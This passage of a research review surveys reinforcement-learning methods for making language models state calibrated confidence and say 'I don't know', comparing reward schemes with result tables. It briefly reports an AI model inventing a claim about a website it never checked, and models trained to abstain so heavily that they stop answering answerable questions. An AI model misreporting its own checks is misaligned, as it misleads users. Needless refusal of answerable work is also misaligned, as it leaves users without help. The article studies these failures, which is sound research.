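Calibrated confidence doesn't require changing the answering model's reward, though. Damani and colleagues also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the binary-graded model's answers were right. Its predictions had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the unfamiliar datasets, not much worse than RLCR. The binary-graded model's responses evidently contain a good deal of information about which answers are doubtful, even though its stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

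### Labeling a false answer and not giving it

One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The right answer is Annick Bricaud. The original model named Lisa Levin with 95% confidence, the binary-graded copy named Laurence C. Smith with 100%, and the RLCR copy named "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25%.

All three answers are false, but the last comes with a warning. If fabrication means presenting a false statement as fact, a false name marked "25% confident" hardly counts, so RLCR can reduce fabrication without reducing the number of false answers. The warning helps a careful reader, who will check the name, but not a program that copies only the answer into a database and will still store a false name.

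The warning was also partly false. In its analysis, the RLCR copy wrote that the society's website and other reliable sources do not provide information on the 2018 winner, but it had no way to look at the website. RLCR's reward depends on the final answer and the stated confidence, so it does not penalize false statements in the reasoning trace or the analysis.

The steady rate of false answers is consistent with both explanations of fabrication. RLCR gives no credit for abstaining, so the incentive to guess remains, and it doesn't grade the trace, so any habit formed there should remain too. The improved calibration supports one premise of the guessing explanation, that models can partly tell which of their answers are doubtful. If they couldn't, credit for abstaining would only make them withhold right and wrong answers alike.

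### Withholding answers below a cutoff

Confidence labels can reduce false answers if someone acts on them, most simply by replacing every answer below a chosen confidence with "I don't know". Wu and colleagues tested a 50% cutoff after training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with the same reward as RLCR but a different algorithm, PPO. They report the share of questions on which the model either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one. Subtracting the model's accuracy without the cutoff from this share shows how many more wrong answers than right ones the cutoff removed.

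On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the model trained with binary grading was right 36.1% of the time and had a good outcome 38.8% of the time, so the cutoff removed only 2.7 percentage points more wrong answers than right ones. For the model trained with the confidence reward, the figures were 39.5% and 78.2%, a difference of 38.7 points. Its false answers must have fallen from 60.5% of questions to at most 21.8%, and training had not reduced its accuracy.

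The same model did much worse on SimpleQA, which is unrelated to mathematics. It could correctly answer only 5.8% of the questions. The cutoff removed more than half of its false answers, lowering them from 94% of questions to between 40% and 46%, compared with between 80% and 86% for the model before training. But at most about 11% of the answers that passed can have been right, even though each had a stated confidence of at least 50%.

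Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, use a measure that doesn't depend on a single confidence cutoff. They sort a model's answers by confidence, keep only the most confident ones, and calculate the share that are wrong. They average this share over every possible coverage, from almost no answers to all of them. The results below are for Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics.

| Training | Wrong, all answers kept (mathematics) | Wrong, averaged over coverage (mathematics) | Wrong, all answers kept (unfamiliar tasks) | Wrong, averaged over coverage (unfamiliar tasks) |
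|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary grading | 33% | 22% | 53% | 44% |
| RLCR | 34% | 20% | 49% | 35% |
| RL-ARC | 34% | 16% | 48% | 34% |

Even the binary-graded model's confidence was somewhat useful for choosing which answers to keep. On unfamiliar tasks, selecting answers this way lowered its error rate by 9 points on average, compared with 14 points for each of the two models trained with confidence rewards.

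In RL-ARC, Lee and Lee's own method, the model states one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. The reward is RLCR's minus an extra penalty. For a right answer, the penalty is 0.4 times the squared difference between the two confidences. For a wrong answer, it is 0.15 times the square of the confidence in the reasoning. The checker still evaluates only the final answer, so RL-ARC doesn't penalize false statements in the trace and can't test the trace-habit explanation.

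The extra penalty also means that the model no longer earns the most reward by reporting its true confidence. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the highest average reward comes from reporting about 47% confidence in the answer and 34% in the reasoning. Rewarding slightly lower confidence may help on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident.

Lee and Lee also ran a control in which they randomly shuffled the confidences of Qwen2.5-7B trained with RL-ARC among its answers, which destroys the link between each answer and its confidence. On unfamiliar tasks, ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still slightly below the 0.20 that RLCR achieved without shuffling. Much of the improvement in ECE on these tasks can therefore come from lowering confidence overall rather than from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

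AUROC is a better measure for anyone who wants to withhold false answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For Qwen2.5-7B on unfamiliar tasks, AUROC was 0.54 with both RLCR and RL-ARC. Damani and colleagues obtained 0.68 on their own unfamiliar datasets after training on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 for binary grading, but only 0.60 after training on mathematics.

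Withholding can also apply to parts of an answer. Wu and colleagues trained versions of their model to write a solution in separate steps and attach a confidence to each, so that a user could see the doubtful steps highlighted. The reward still depended only on the final result. On BeyondAIME, this training made false steps easier to spot but no less common. GPT-5 judged 56% of the steps correct before the training and 50% or 54% after it, depending on how the reward combined the confidences. The confidences became better at separating right steps from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.62 to 0.74 or 0.79.

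### Where accuracy fell

Damani and colleagues trained a version of RLCR for mathematics with a supervised warm-up, and it was markedly less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. The model's uncertainty analyses tended to be generic on the 15,000 BigMath problems used for training, so they first had it imitate 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1 that were more specific. On mathematics, this version had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.10 for plain RLCR, and almost the same accuracy. On five unfamiliar datasets, its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR and 52.5% for binary grading.

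Damani and colleagues read the model's responses and found that, after the warm-up, it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. They had first suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget what it knew. Adding one sentence to the prompt, which told the model not to insert arbitrary numbers for questions unrelated to mathematics, raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit and had little to do with a confidence score.

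Other groups found that plain RLCR lowered accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent, and its last column is for each group's own alternative, which is RL-ARC in the first three rows and DCPO, described below, in the last two.

| Model and test | Binary grading | RLCR | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9 | 54.8 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
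| Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 59.5 | 52.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 32.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.0 | 26.7 | 31.4 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a loss of 7.2 points is about two problems. The loss on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, suggests the losses aren't confined to one small test.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They prove that improving accuracy and improving calibration pull a model's parameters in conflicting directions when the model is overconfident but its more confident responses are still right more often than its less confident ones. In that case, an update that makes right responses more likely also makes confident responses more likely, which raises average confidence when better calibration requires lowering it. This is compatible with the proof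 by Damani and colleagues that honest confidence and the best available answer together earn the most reward, because that proof concerns the best final behavior, while the conflict arises in the updates during training.

The proposed remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), splits each response into two parts. It applies ordinary binary grading to the reasoning and the answer, and a separate reward only to the few tokens that state the confidence. The target for the stated confidence combines whether that answer was right with the share of right answers in the group. For example, if two of eight responses are right and the two components have equal weight, the target is 0.625 for a right response and 0.125 for a wrong one. Including the group's average makes the target less erratic than a plain 1 or 0.

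On AIME 2024, DCPO had an expected calibration error of 0.19, compared with 0.22 for RLCR and 0.52 for binary grading, and it avoided RLCR's loss of accuracy. Across five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and RLCR 56.5%. Binary grading averaged 60.4% in one evaluation but 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence. RLCR was only about one point below the second figure, so part of its apparent loss of accuracy may come from asking the model to state its confidence.

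Rewarding Doubt, the method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues, separates the two more completely because it trains only the confidence. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. On medical exam questions, which the training did not include, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, ECE barely changed (0.28 to 0.29), though AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

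DCPO and Rewarding Doubt show most clearly that a model can become better calibrated without guessing less. Under DCPO, binary grading still gives full reward for every lucky guess, yet the model learns to report calibrated confidence. Under Rewarding Doubt, about 37% of answers were false both before and after training. Neither method gives the model a reason to replace a bad guess with "I don't know".

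### Does stated confidence measure correctness at all?

A cutoff helps only if the stated confidence reflects the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that in current models it more closely reflects how readily the model stands by its answer.

Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested eight models, four of them reasoning models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a fictitious user or to replace it with "I don't know". The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The difference was about as large for reasoning models as for the others.

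This difference could arise even if stated confidence were an honest estimate of correctness. If a model keeps every answer above 60% confidence and drops the rest, its confidence predicts the choice perfectly, yet many answers given at 70% confidence will still be wrong. To rule this out, Kumaran used the probabilities that non-reasoning models assigned to the answer options, which tracked correctness better than stated confidence did. The part of stated confidence that these probabilities could not account for still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but did not predict correctness (0.49). Part of the confidence these models state is therefore unrelated to the evidence for the answer. The check is less conclusive for reasoning models because their final answer probabilities are a poorer guide to correctness.

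Kumaran did not test models trained with calibration rewards, and there is reason to expect them to differ. These rewards depend on whether the answer was right, so readiness to commit to an answer does not by itself raise the reward. If a model has a 60% chance of being right but its readiness to commit pushes its stated confidence to 90%, its RLCR reward is on average 0.09 points lower than if it had stated 60%. Training should gradually remove this effect on stated confidence.

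The results on familiar tasks fit this expectation. AUROC for correctness rose from 0.59 to 0.86 with Rewarding Doubt. Wu and colleagues obtained 0.90 on BeyondAIME, against 0.79 with binary grading. On unfamiliar tasks, Lee and Lee found an AUROC of 0.54, which suggests that the correction doesn't carry over reliably, and Kumaran's objection still largely applies there. A direct answer would require repeating the two-step test on a model before and after calibration training.

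Such a test could also show whether calibration training affects abstention. Kumaran recorded the internal activations of Google's Gemma 4 just after it answered, before it was told that it could withdraw the answer. The activations predicted whether the model would withdraw its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.66. Shifting the activations in a direction associated with low stated confidence made the model abstain more often. If one internal state influences both stated confidence and the decision to abstain, a model that learns to report lower confidence might also say "I don't know" more often when it has the option, even though its reward gives no credit for abstaining. The main RLCR experiments can't show whether this happens, because they required an answer to every question.

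## Does giving credit for "I don't know" reduce false answers, and what does it cost in accuracy?

A model trained with a confidence reward still guesses. Other experiments change the reward for saying "I don't know", which tests the guessing explanation more directly. Compared with binary grading, credit for abstaining reduced false answers in almost every experiment, often by more than half. Excluding models that stopped answering altogether, the drop in right answers relative to binary grading ranged from none in some models to two thirds in one.

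### How binary grading removes refusals

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied problems that have no answer. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition mathematics problems, for instance by deleting a condition that the solution needs. In a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015, it replaced that range with "some positive integers", which makes the result impossible to calculate.

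Song and colleagues first trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on solvable problems with binary grading. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply never earned a point because every training problem had an answer. After training, all four models refused unanswerable problems less often, and in some cases refusals fell by more than 80%. On a separate set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterward. The researchers call this drop in refusals the hallucination tax.

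When 10% of the training problems were replaced with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 79%, up from zero with ordinary training. The smallest model barely changed (0% to 4%) and learned to refuse only when at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Across five tests of solvable mathematics, the four models lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy on average. The loss was larger when half of the training problems were unanswerable, with accuracy falling from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

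These models may have learned only to spot a missing condition in a problem, which is different from recognizing that they don't know a fact. Their refusals carried over to factual questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of these instead of 9%. But Song and colleagues did not test factual questions that do have answers, so a model that refused every factual question would score just as well.

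### The closest thing to a controlled test

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared binary and ternary rewards on questions that do have answers. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages. The binary reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which GRPO's normalization makes equivalent to 1 and 0. The ternary reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention. The prompt told the models to reason step by step and to answer "I don't know" if uncertain. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged the answers. Neither reward depended on the reasoning trace, and adding a reward for reasoning quality left the number of false answers about the same.

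The models answered factual questions from four tests: CRAG, NaturalQuestions (NQ), HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. They answered with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The table gives averages over the four tests, in percent.

| Model and setting | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 41 |
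| | Binary | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 52 |
| | Ternary | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 70 |
| Llama, without documents | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 38 |
| | Binary | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 37 |
| | Ternary | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 60 |
| Qwen, with documents | None | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 | 45 |
| | Binary | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 | 49 |
| | Ternary | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 72 |
| Qwen, without documents | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 27 |
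| | Binary | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 29 |
| | Ternary | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 59 |

For Llama with documents, the ternary reward lowered false answers from 47.7% to 18.8% and accuracy from 52.2% to 44.4%, compared with the binary reward. Per hundred questions, the model gave about 37 fewer answers, of which about 29 would have been wrong and 8 right. Withholding the same number at random would have lost about 19 right answers. About 79% of the withheld answers were wrong in this setting, and between 78% and 88% were wrong in the other three. These are net figures, since the models trained with each reward may get different questions right.

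Accuracy fell least on CRAG, the source of the training questions. There, Llama with documents gave 20 fewer false answers per hundred questions and lost fewer than 4 right ones. On MuSiQue, its false answers fell from 73.7% to 15.9%, but its right answers also fell by more than two fifths, from 26.1% to 15.0%.

The binary-graded copies abstained on at most 2% of questions on average, although the prompt told them to admit uncertainty. In three of the four settings, they gave more false answers than the untrained model. For example, Llama without documents abstained on 14.8% of questions before training. After binary-graded training, it answered every question, which raised its share of right answers by 4.6 points and its share of wrong answers by 10.2 points. The hallucination tax therefore also applies to factual questions with known answers.

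This is close to direct evidence that a reward can produce false statements, but binary grading accounts for only part of the problem here. Llama gave false answers to 53% of the questions before this training and 63% after it. The initial 53% may come from pretraining, Meta's post-training or both, and the experiment can't separate them.

### Do the new abstentions fall on the right questions?

If credit for abstaining works by making bad guesses score worse than abstaining, the model should abstain mostly where it is likely to be wrong. Wei and colleagues picked out the CRAG questions that almost none of their trained models answered correctly. The binary-graded Llama gave false answers to nearly all of them. The ternary-graded copy abstained on 84.5% of them, compared with 24% of CRAG as a whole, and gave false answers to the rest. During training, abstentions also became more common in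 groups of responses that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups with at least one right answer.

Wei and colleagues ran a sharper test by training Llama with four different amounts of credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining a, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. The last column of the table shows how many of the answers given up at each step were right, calculated from the changes between rows.

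| Credit for abstaining | Answer threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 17% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 13% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 63% |

False answers fall each time the threshold rises, as the guessing explanation predicts. It also predicts that raising the threshold from 0% to 25% should remove answers with less than a 25% chance of being right, and 17% of the removed answers were right. Raising it from 50% to 75% should remove answers with a chance between those values, and 63% were right. The step from 25% to 50% fits less well, because 13% of the removed answers were right, below the expected range of 25% to 50%. Each row comes from a separate training run, so small differences may be noise. The 63% is also an average,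 so the removed answers could be a mixture of some that were almost certain to be right and others that were almost certain to be wrong. Checking this would require a breakdown by question.

More credit isn't always better. The last step, from a credit of 0 to +0.5, reduced false answers by 3.6 points but also reduced right answers by 6.1 points. A user who considers a false answer as bad as a right answer is good would prefer the model trained with a credit of 0.

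Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found a similar dose response in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained to search Wikipedia before answering. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering earned more on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right was higher than the credit for abstaining.

| Credit and answer threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered |
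|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% | 75% |

Here the model responded only partly to the incentive. With a credit of 0.8, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%, and so should be right on more than 80% of the questions it answers, but it was right on 75%. Raising the credit from 0.6 to 0.8 changed its behavior very little.

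Abstention doesn't always change this gradually. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, coverage dropped abruptly, so the amount of credit alone doesn't determine how often a model abstains.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving credit for abstaining only where the model seemed to lack the knowledge. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and labeled the question unknown if all were wrong. One version rewarded abstention on unknown questions and used binary grading on the rest. With this version, Llama with documents averaged 38.3% false answers and 50.0% right ones over the four tests. The plain ternary reward reduced false answers much more. A likely reason is that a question counted as known if even one of the 256 answers was right, so a guess still earned more than an abstention on many questions that the model almost always got wrong.

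### Tests that found a higher price

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same two base models and reward values, but trained the models on 19,200 questions from NQ and gave them no documents. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of right answers, then the percentage of false answers, and the model abstained on the rest. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks.

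| Model and test | Untrained | Binary | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ | 38.7 / 55.3 | 56.3 / 43.7 | 34.9 / 11.5 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 61.4 / 6.3 |
| Llama, BioASQ | 55.8 / 43.9 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 83.7 / 15.8 | 85.2 / 14.8 | 85.5 / 11.5 |
| Llama, BIG-Bench Hard | 64.3 / 33.6 | 63.2 / 36.8 | 53.4 / 18.5 |
| Qwen, NQ | 23.0 / 44.5 | 37.0 / 63.0 | 11.9 / 5.1 |
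| Qwen, GSM8K | 89.1 / 10.4 | 91.4 / 8.6 | 88.5 / 8.5 |
| Qwen, BIG-Bench Hard | 67.5 / 26.7 | 71.5 / 28.4 | 61.5 / 22.9 |

False answers again fell sharply on questions of fact, but this time far more right answers were lost as well. On NQ, Llama's right answers fell by 21.4 points and its false answers by 32.2 points, so only 60% of the lost answers were wrong. When Wei and colleagues trained the same model on CRAG with a ternary reward and tested it on NQ without documents, accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, while false answers fell by 21.7 points.

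Most of the 21.4-point gap is improvement that the ternary-graded copy missed, rather than knowledge it lost. Training on NQ with binary grading raised Llama's accuracy on NQ by 17.6 points, from 38.7% to 56.3%, while the ternary-graded copy ended 3.8 points below the untrained model. Gao and colleagues found that abstentions multiply early in training, before the model has learned to answer more questions. In the experiment on CRAG, binary grading raised accuracy on NQ by only 3.5 points.

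Whether fewer false answers are worth the lost accuracy depends on how harmful a false answer is. For Llama on NQ, the ternary-graded model is the better choice if a false answer does at least two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. In the main Llama comparison by Wei and colleagues, it is the better choice if the harm is more than about a quarter of the good.

The results were different for mathematics. Wei and colleagues reported that their ternary-graded Llama also improved on GSM8K, where false answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. They did not report results for a binary-graded copy on that test, but the table above includes them. For Llama, the ternary reward still looks better, with 11.5% false answers against 14.8% and no loss of accuracy. For Qwen, it had no benefit, since false answers were the same as under binary grading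 and accuracy was almost three points lower. On BIG-Bench Hard, both models were about ten points less accurate with the ternary reward than with binary grading.

### A small test with an awkward result

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the credit for abstaining on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B. Each cell shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

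| Credit for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

With four options, a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so a threshold of 25% gives a model no reason to abstain. Neither model abstained at that setting. As the credit for abstaining rose, Granite soon stopped answering altogether, while Qwen3-4B increased its abstentions gradually. About 70% of the answers Qwen3-4B stopped giving between the lowest and highest credit were wrong, similar to the other experiments.

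However, the results look poor compared with the untrained Qwen3-4B. With a credit of 0, the trained model gave as many false answers as before and about ten points fewer right ones. With a credit of 0.3, right and wrong answers both fell by about 17 points. Offering the untrained model the "I don't know" option would have worked at least as well, unless a false answer does more harm than a right answer does good. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points.

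In another part of the study, a model abstained too rarely for the credit to have any effect. Before training, Granite abstained in only 0.03% of cases on open-ended mathematics problems. After training with a credit of −0.25 it never abstained, and its false answers fell from 54% to 34% only because it solved more problems. Jha and colleagues then tried a supervised warm-up on examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know", followed by reinforcement learning with a credit of −0.5. This model abstained on 39% of problems. It gave fewer false answers than the model trained without the warm-up (26% rather than 34%), but it also solved far fewer problems (35% rather than 66%). Most of that loss in accuracy probably comes from the warm-up examples, which had taught the model to abstain at random.

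### Adjusting the credit to the question

*TIAR* adjusts the credit for abstaining according to how hard the question is for the model. It starts with the ternary reward and GRPO's usual advantages, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. Each abstention therefore gains 0.6 if one attempt in five is right, and loses 1 if every attempt is right. Right and wrong answers keep their original advantages.

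The change made little difference. On AbstentionBench, a collection of tests with answerable and unanswerable questions, the adjusted version had a better abstention score than the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets. That score combines how many unanswerable questions the model declines with how many of its abstentions are justified. Average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the plain reward.

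Each result comes from a single training run, and the runs vary considerably. On FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time, Llama's accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% with three tenths of the adjustment, 56% with half and 55% with all of it. An adjustment with a steady effect would be unlikely to produce such a dip, so differences of a point or two between the methods mean little. *TIAR* did not train a binary-graded copy, so it does not estimate how much abstention lowers accuracy compared with binary grading.

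### Credit only for questions without answers

Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, also used unanswerable questions, with a reward that penalizes needless abstention as well. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1, so guessing has a larger advantage over abstaining than under binary grading. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and correctly explaining what is missing earns another 0.7. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning with this reward on a set of questions of which about 30% were unanswerable.

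| Training | Right, answerable questions | Abstained, answerable questions | Abstained, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Full training, no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |

Including unanswerable questions lowered accuracy on the answerable ones by 10.3 points, a much larger drop than Song and colleagues reported. On answerable questions, abstentions replaced about as many right answers as wrong ones. The model evidently could not reliably tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, since it abstained on a fifth of the answerable ones even though the reward strongly discouraged this. Without the penalty, it abstained on more than a third.

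Prompting also produced these refusals without reinforcement learning. When Zhai and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, the untrained model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 59.2%, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly to 50.4%. The model therefore already had at least some ability to abstain, and a prompt with one unanswerable example was enough to elicit it.

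### Compared with the untrained model

A binary-graded model is a demanding baseline for accuracy, because it answers every question and guesses some correctly. A developer deciding whether to train a model at all would instead compare the result with the model before training. On that comparison, false answers fell by 32 to 49 percentage points in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.4% for Llama with documents. It fell in the other three settings, by about one point for Llama without documents and Qwen with documents, and from 22.7% to 18.6% for Qwen without documents.

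Access to documents may explain why only one setting shows a gain. A model given documents that contain the answer can learn to read them more carefully, and the ternary reward still reinforces that. Without documents, the model has to rely on what it remembers, and training can add few facts because the set has only 656 questions, according to *TIAR*. False answers can fall without much extra abstention. On CRAG's comparison questions, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", the trained Llama's false answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while its abstentions rose by only about four percentage points. Right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, which accounts for most of that drop.

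The models trained by Gao and colleagues did worse. With the ternary reward, Llama's accuracy on BioASQ fell from 55.8% before training to 39.0%, and Qwen's accuracy on NQ fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. These models gave far fewer false answers than before, but they also no longer got many questions right that they had previously answered correctly.

When Wei and colleagues trained the larger Llama-3.3-70B with the ternary reward, its average false-answer rate across the four tests fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. The smaller Llama's rate had fallen by almost two thirds in the same setting. The 70B model already abstained on about a fifth of the questions before this training, so it had fewer wrong guesses to eliminate. The experiment didn't include a binary-graded copy of the 70B model, so it can't show how much accuracy binary grading would have added.

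## Why do some models trained this way stop answering altogether?

In the experiment by Jha and colleagues, Granite-3.3-2B stopped answering altogether when abstaining earned a credit of 0.3, even though answering would still have scored better on average whenever the model had more than a 65% chance of being right. Training adjusts a model in small steps, which may not lead to the highest-scoring policy. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that under some conditions these steps lead the model to abstain on nearly every question, including ones it can answer.

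### How hard questions silence easy ones

Che and colleagues treat abstention as a discrete action. On each question, the model either answers, with probability h, or says "I don't know". A number inside the model, v, sets this probability. At v = 0 the model answers half the time, and h approaches 1 or 0 as v becomes very positive or very negative. Under a ternary reward with a penalty of λ for wrong answers, training pushes v by an average amount proportional to

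h × (1 − h) × [p − λ(1 − p)],

where p is again the chance of being right and the bracket is the expected score of answering. As in Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, the push is upward when answering scores better than abstaining. If every question had its own v, training would end close to the rational rule.

In a real model, however, all questions share the same parameters. In a training set like the one Che and colleagues built, the model has roughly a 25% chance of being right on 80% of the questions and a 95% chance on the rest. If λ is 4.5, the answer threshold is 82%. Answering a hard question then loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. Across the whole set, answering loses about 2.4 points per question, so training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, even on the easy questions it should keep answering. The model could learn to tell easy questions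 from hard ones, but in this analysis that takes much longer than lowering the general tendency.

Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model's behavior, called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the departure. One might expect it to pull the model back toward answering. Che and colleagues show that its pull on v is

β × h × (1 − h) × (v₀ − v),

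where v₀ is the original value of v and β is the weight of the penalty. The factor h × (1 − h) appears here too. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so the push from the reward and the pull from the penalty fade together. A pull that kept its strength would eventually balance the fading push and leave the model answering at least occasionally.

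The KL penalty is also too small to make silence score worse than answering. For a model that originally answers 88% of questions, complete silence has a divergence of 2.1. Even with β at 0.05, the top of the range that Che and colleagues consider typical, the penalty is 0.11 points per question, while answering 88% of the questions in the example loses about 2.1 points per question.

As a model stops answering, its average reward rises from well below zero toward zero, so the collapse looks like progress on a training chart. In Che and colleagues' analysis, the collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average, the model uses a shared mechanism to decide whether to answer different questions, and it can abstain during training.

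### How GRPO changes the penalty

GRPO adds a separate problem. *EchoSpec* proved that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose that 15 of the 16 responses in a group abstain and one is wrong. The table shows the calculation for two penalties.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Average reward of the group | −0.0625 | −0.5625 |
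| Standard deviation | 0.242 | 2.179 |
| Advantage of the wrong answer | −3.87 | −3.87 |

If the one answer among 16 responses is right, its advantage is +3.87. In general, a lone answer among n responses gets an advantage of plus or minus √(n − 1). *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that this is the largest advantage possible in a group of that size.

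A lone answer with probability p of being right therefore has an average advantage of 3.87 × (2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half. The designer may have chosen λ = 9 to set a threshold of 90%, but once answers are rare, the effective threshold is 50%. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, giving it loses 2 points on average under the designer's rule, yet GRPO makes that answer more likely.

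While answers are still common, GRPO makes the model less likely to answer such a question, as intended. This push and the opposite one balance at an answer rate on the order of one in n. For questions between the 50% and 90% thresholds, the group size therefore determines how often the model answers, and the penalty has little effect.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests matching λ to the stakes, with λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 50% and 99%. With normalized advantages and rare answers, both values would push the model toward a threshold of 50%.

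Che and colleagues checked the cancellation by training a four-parameter answering switch on top of an unchanged language model, with penalties of up to 9. Once answers were rare, the push did not depend on the penalty at any setting they tested. Enlarging the groups from 64 to 256 responses moved the changeover to an answer rate 3.79 times lower, close to the predicted factor of 4.

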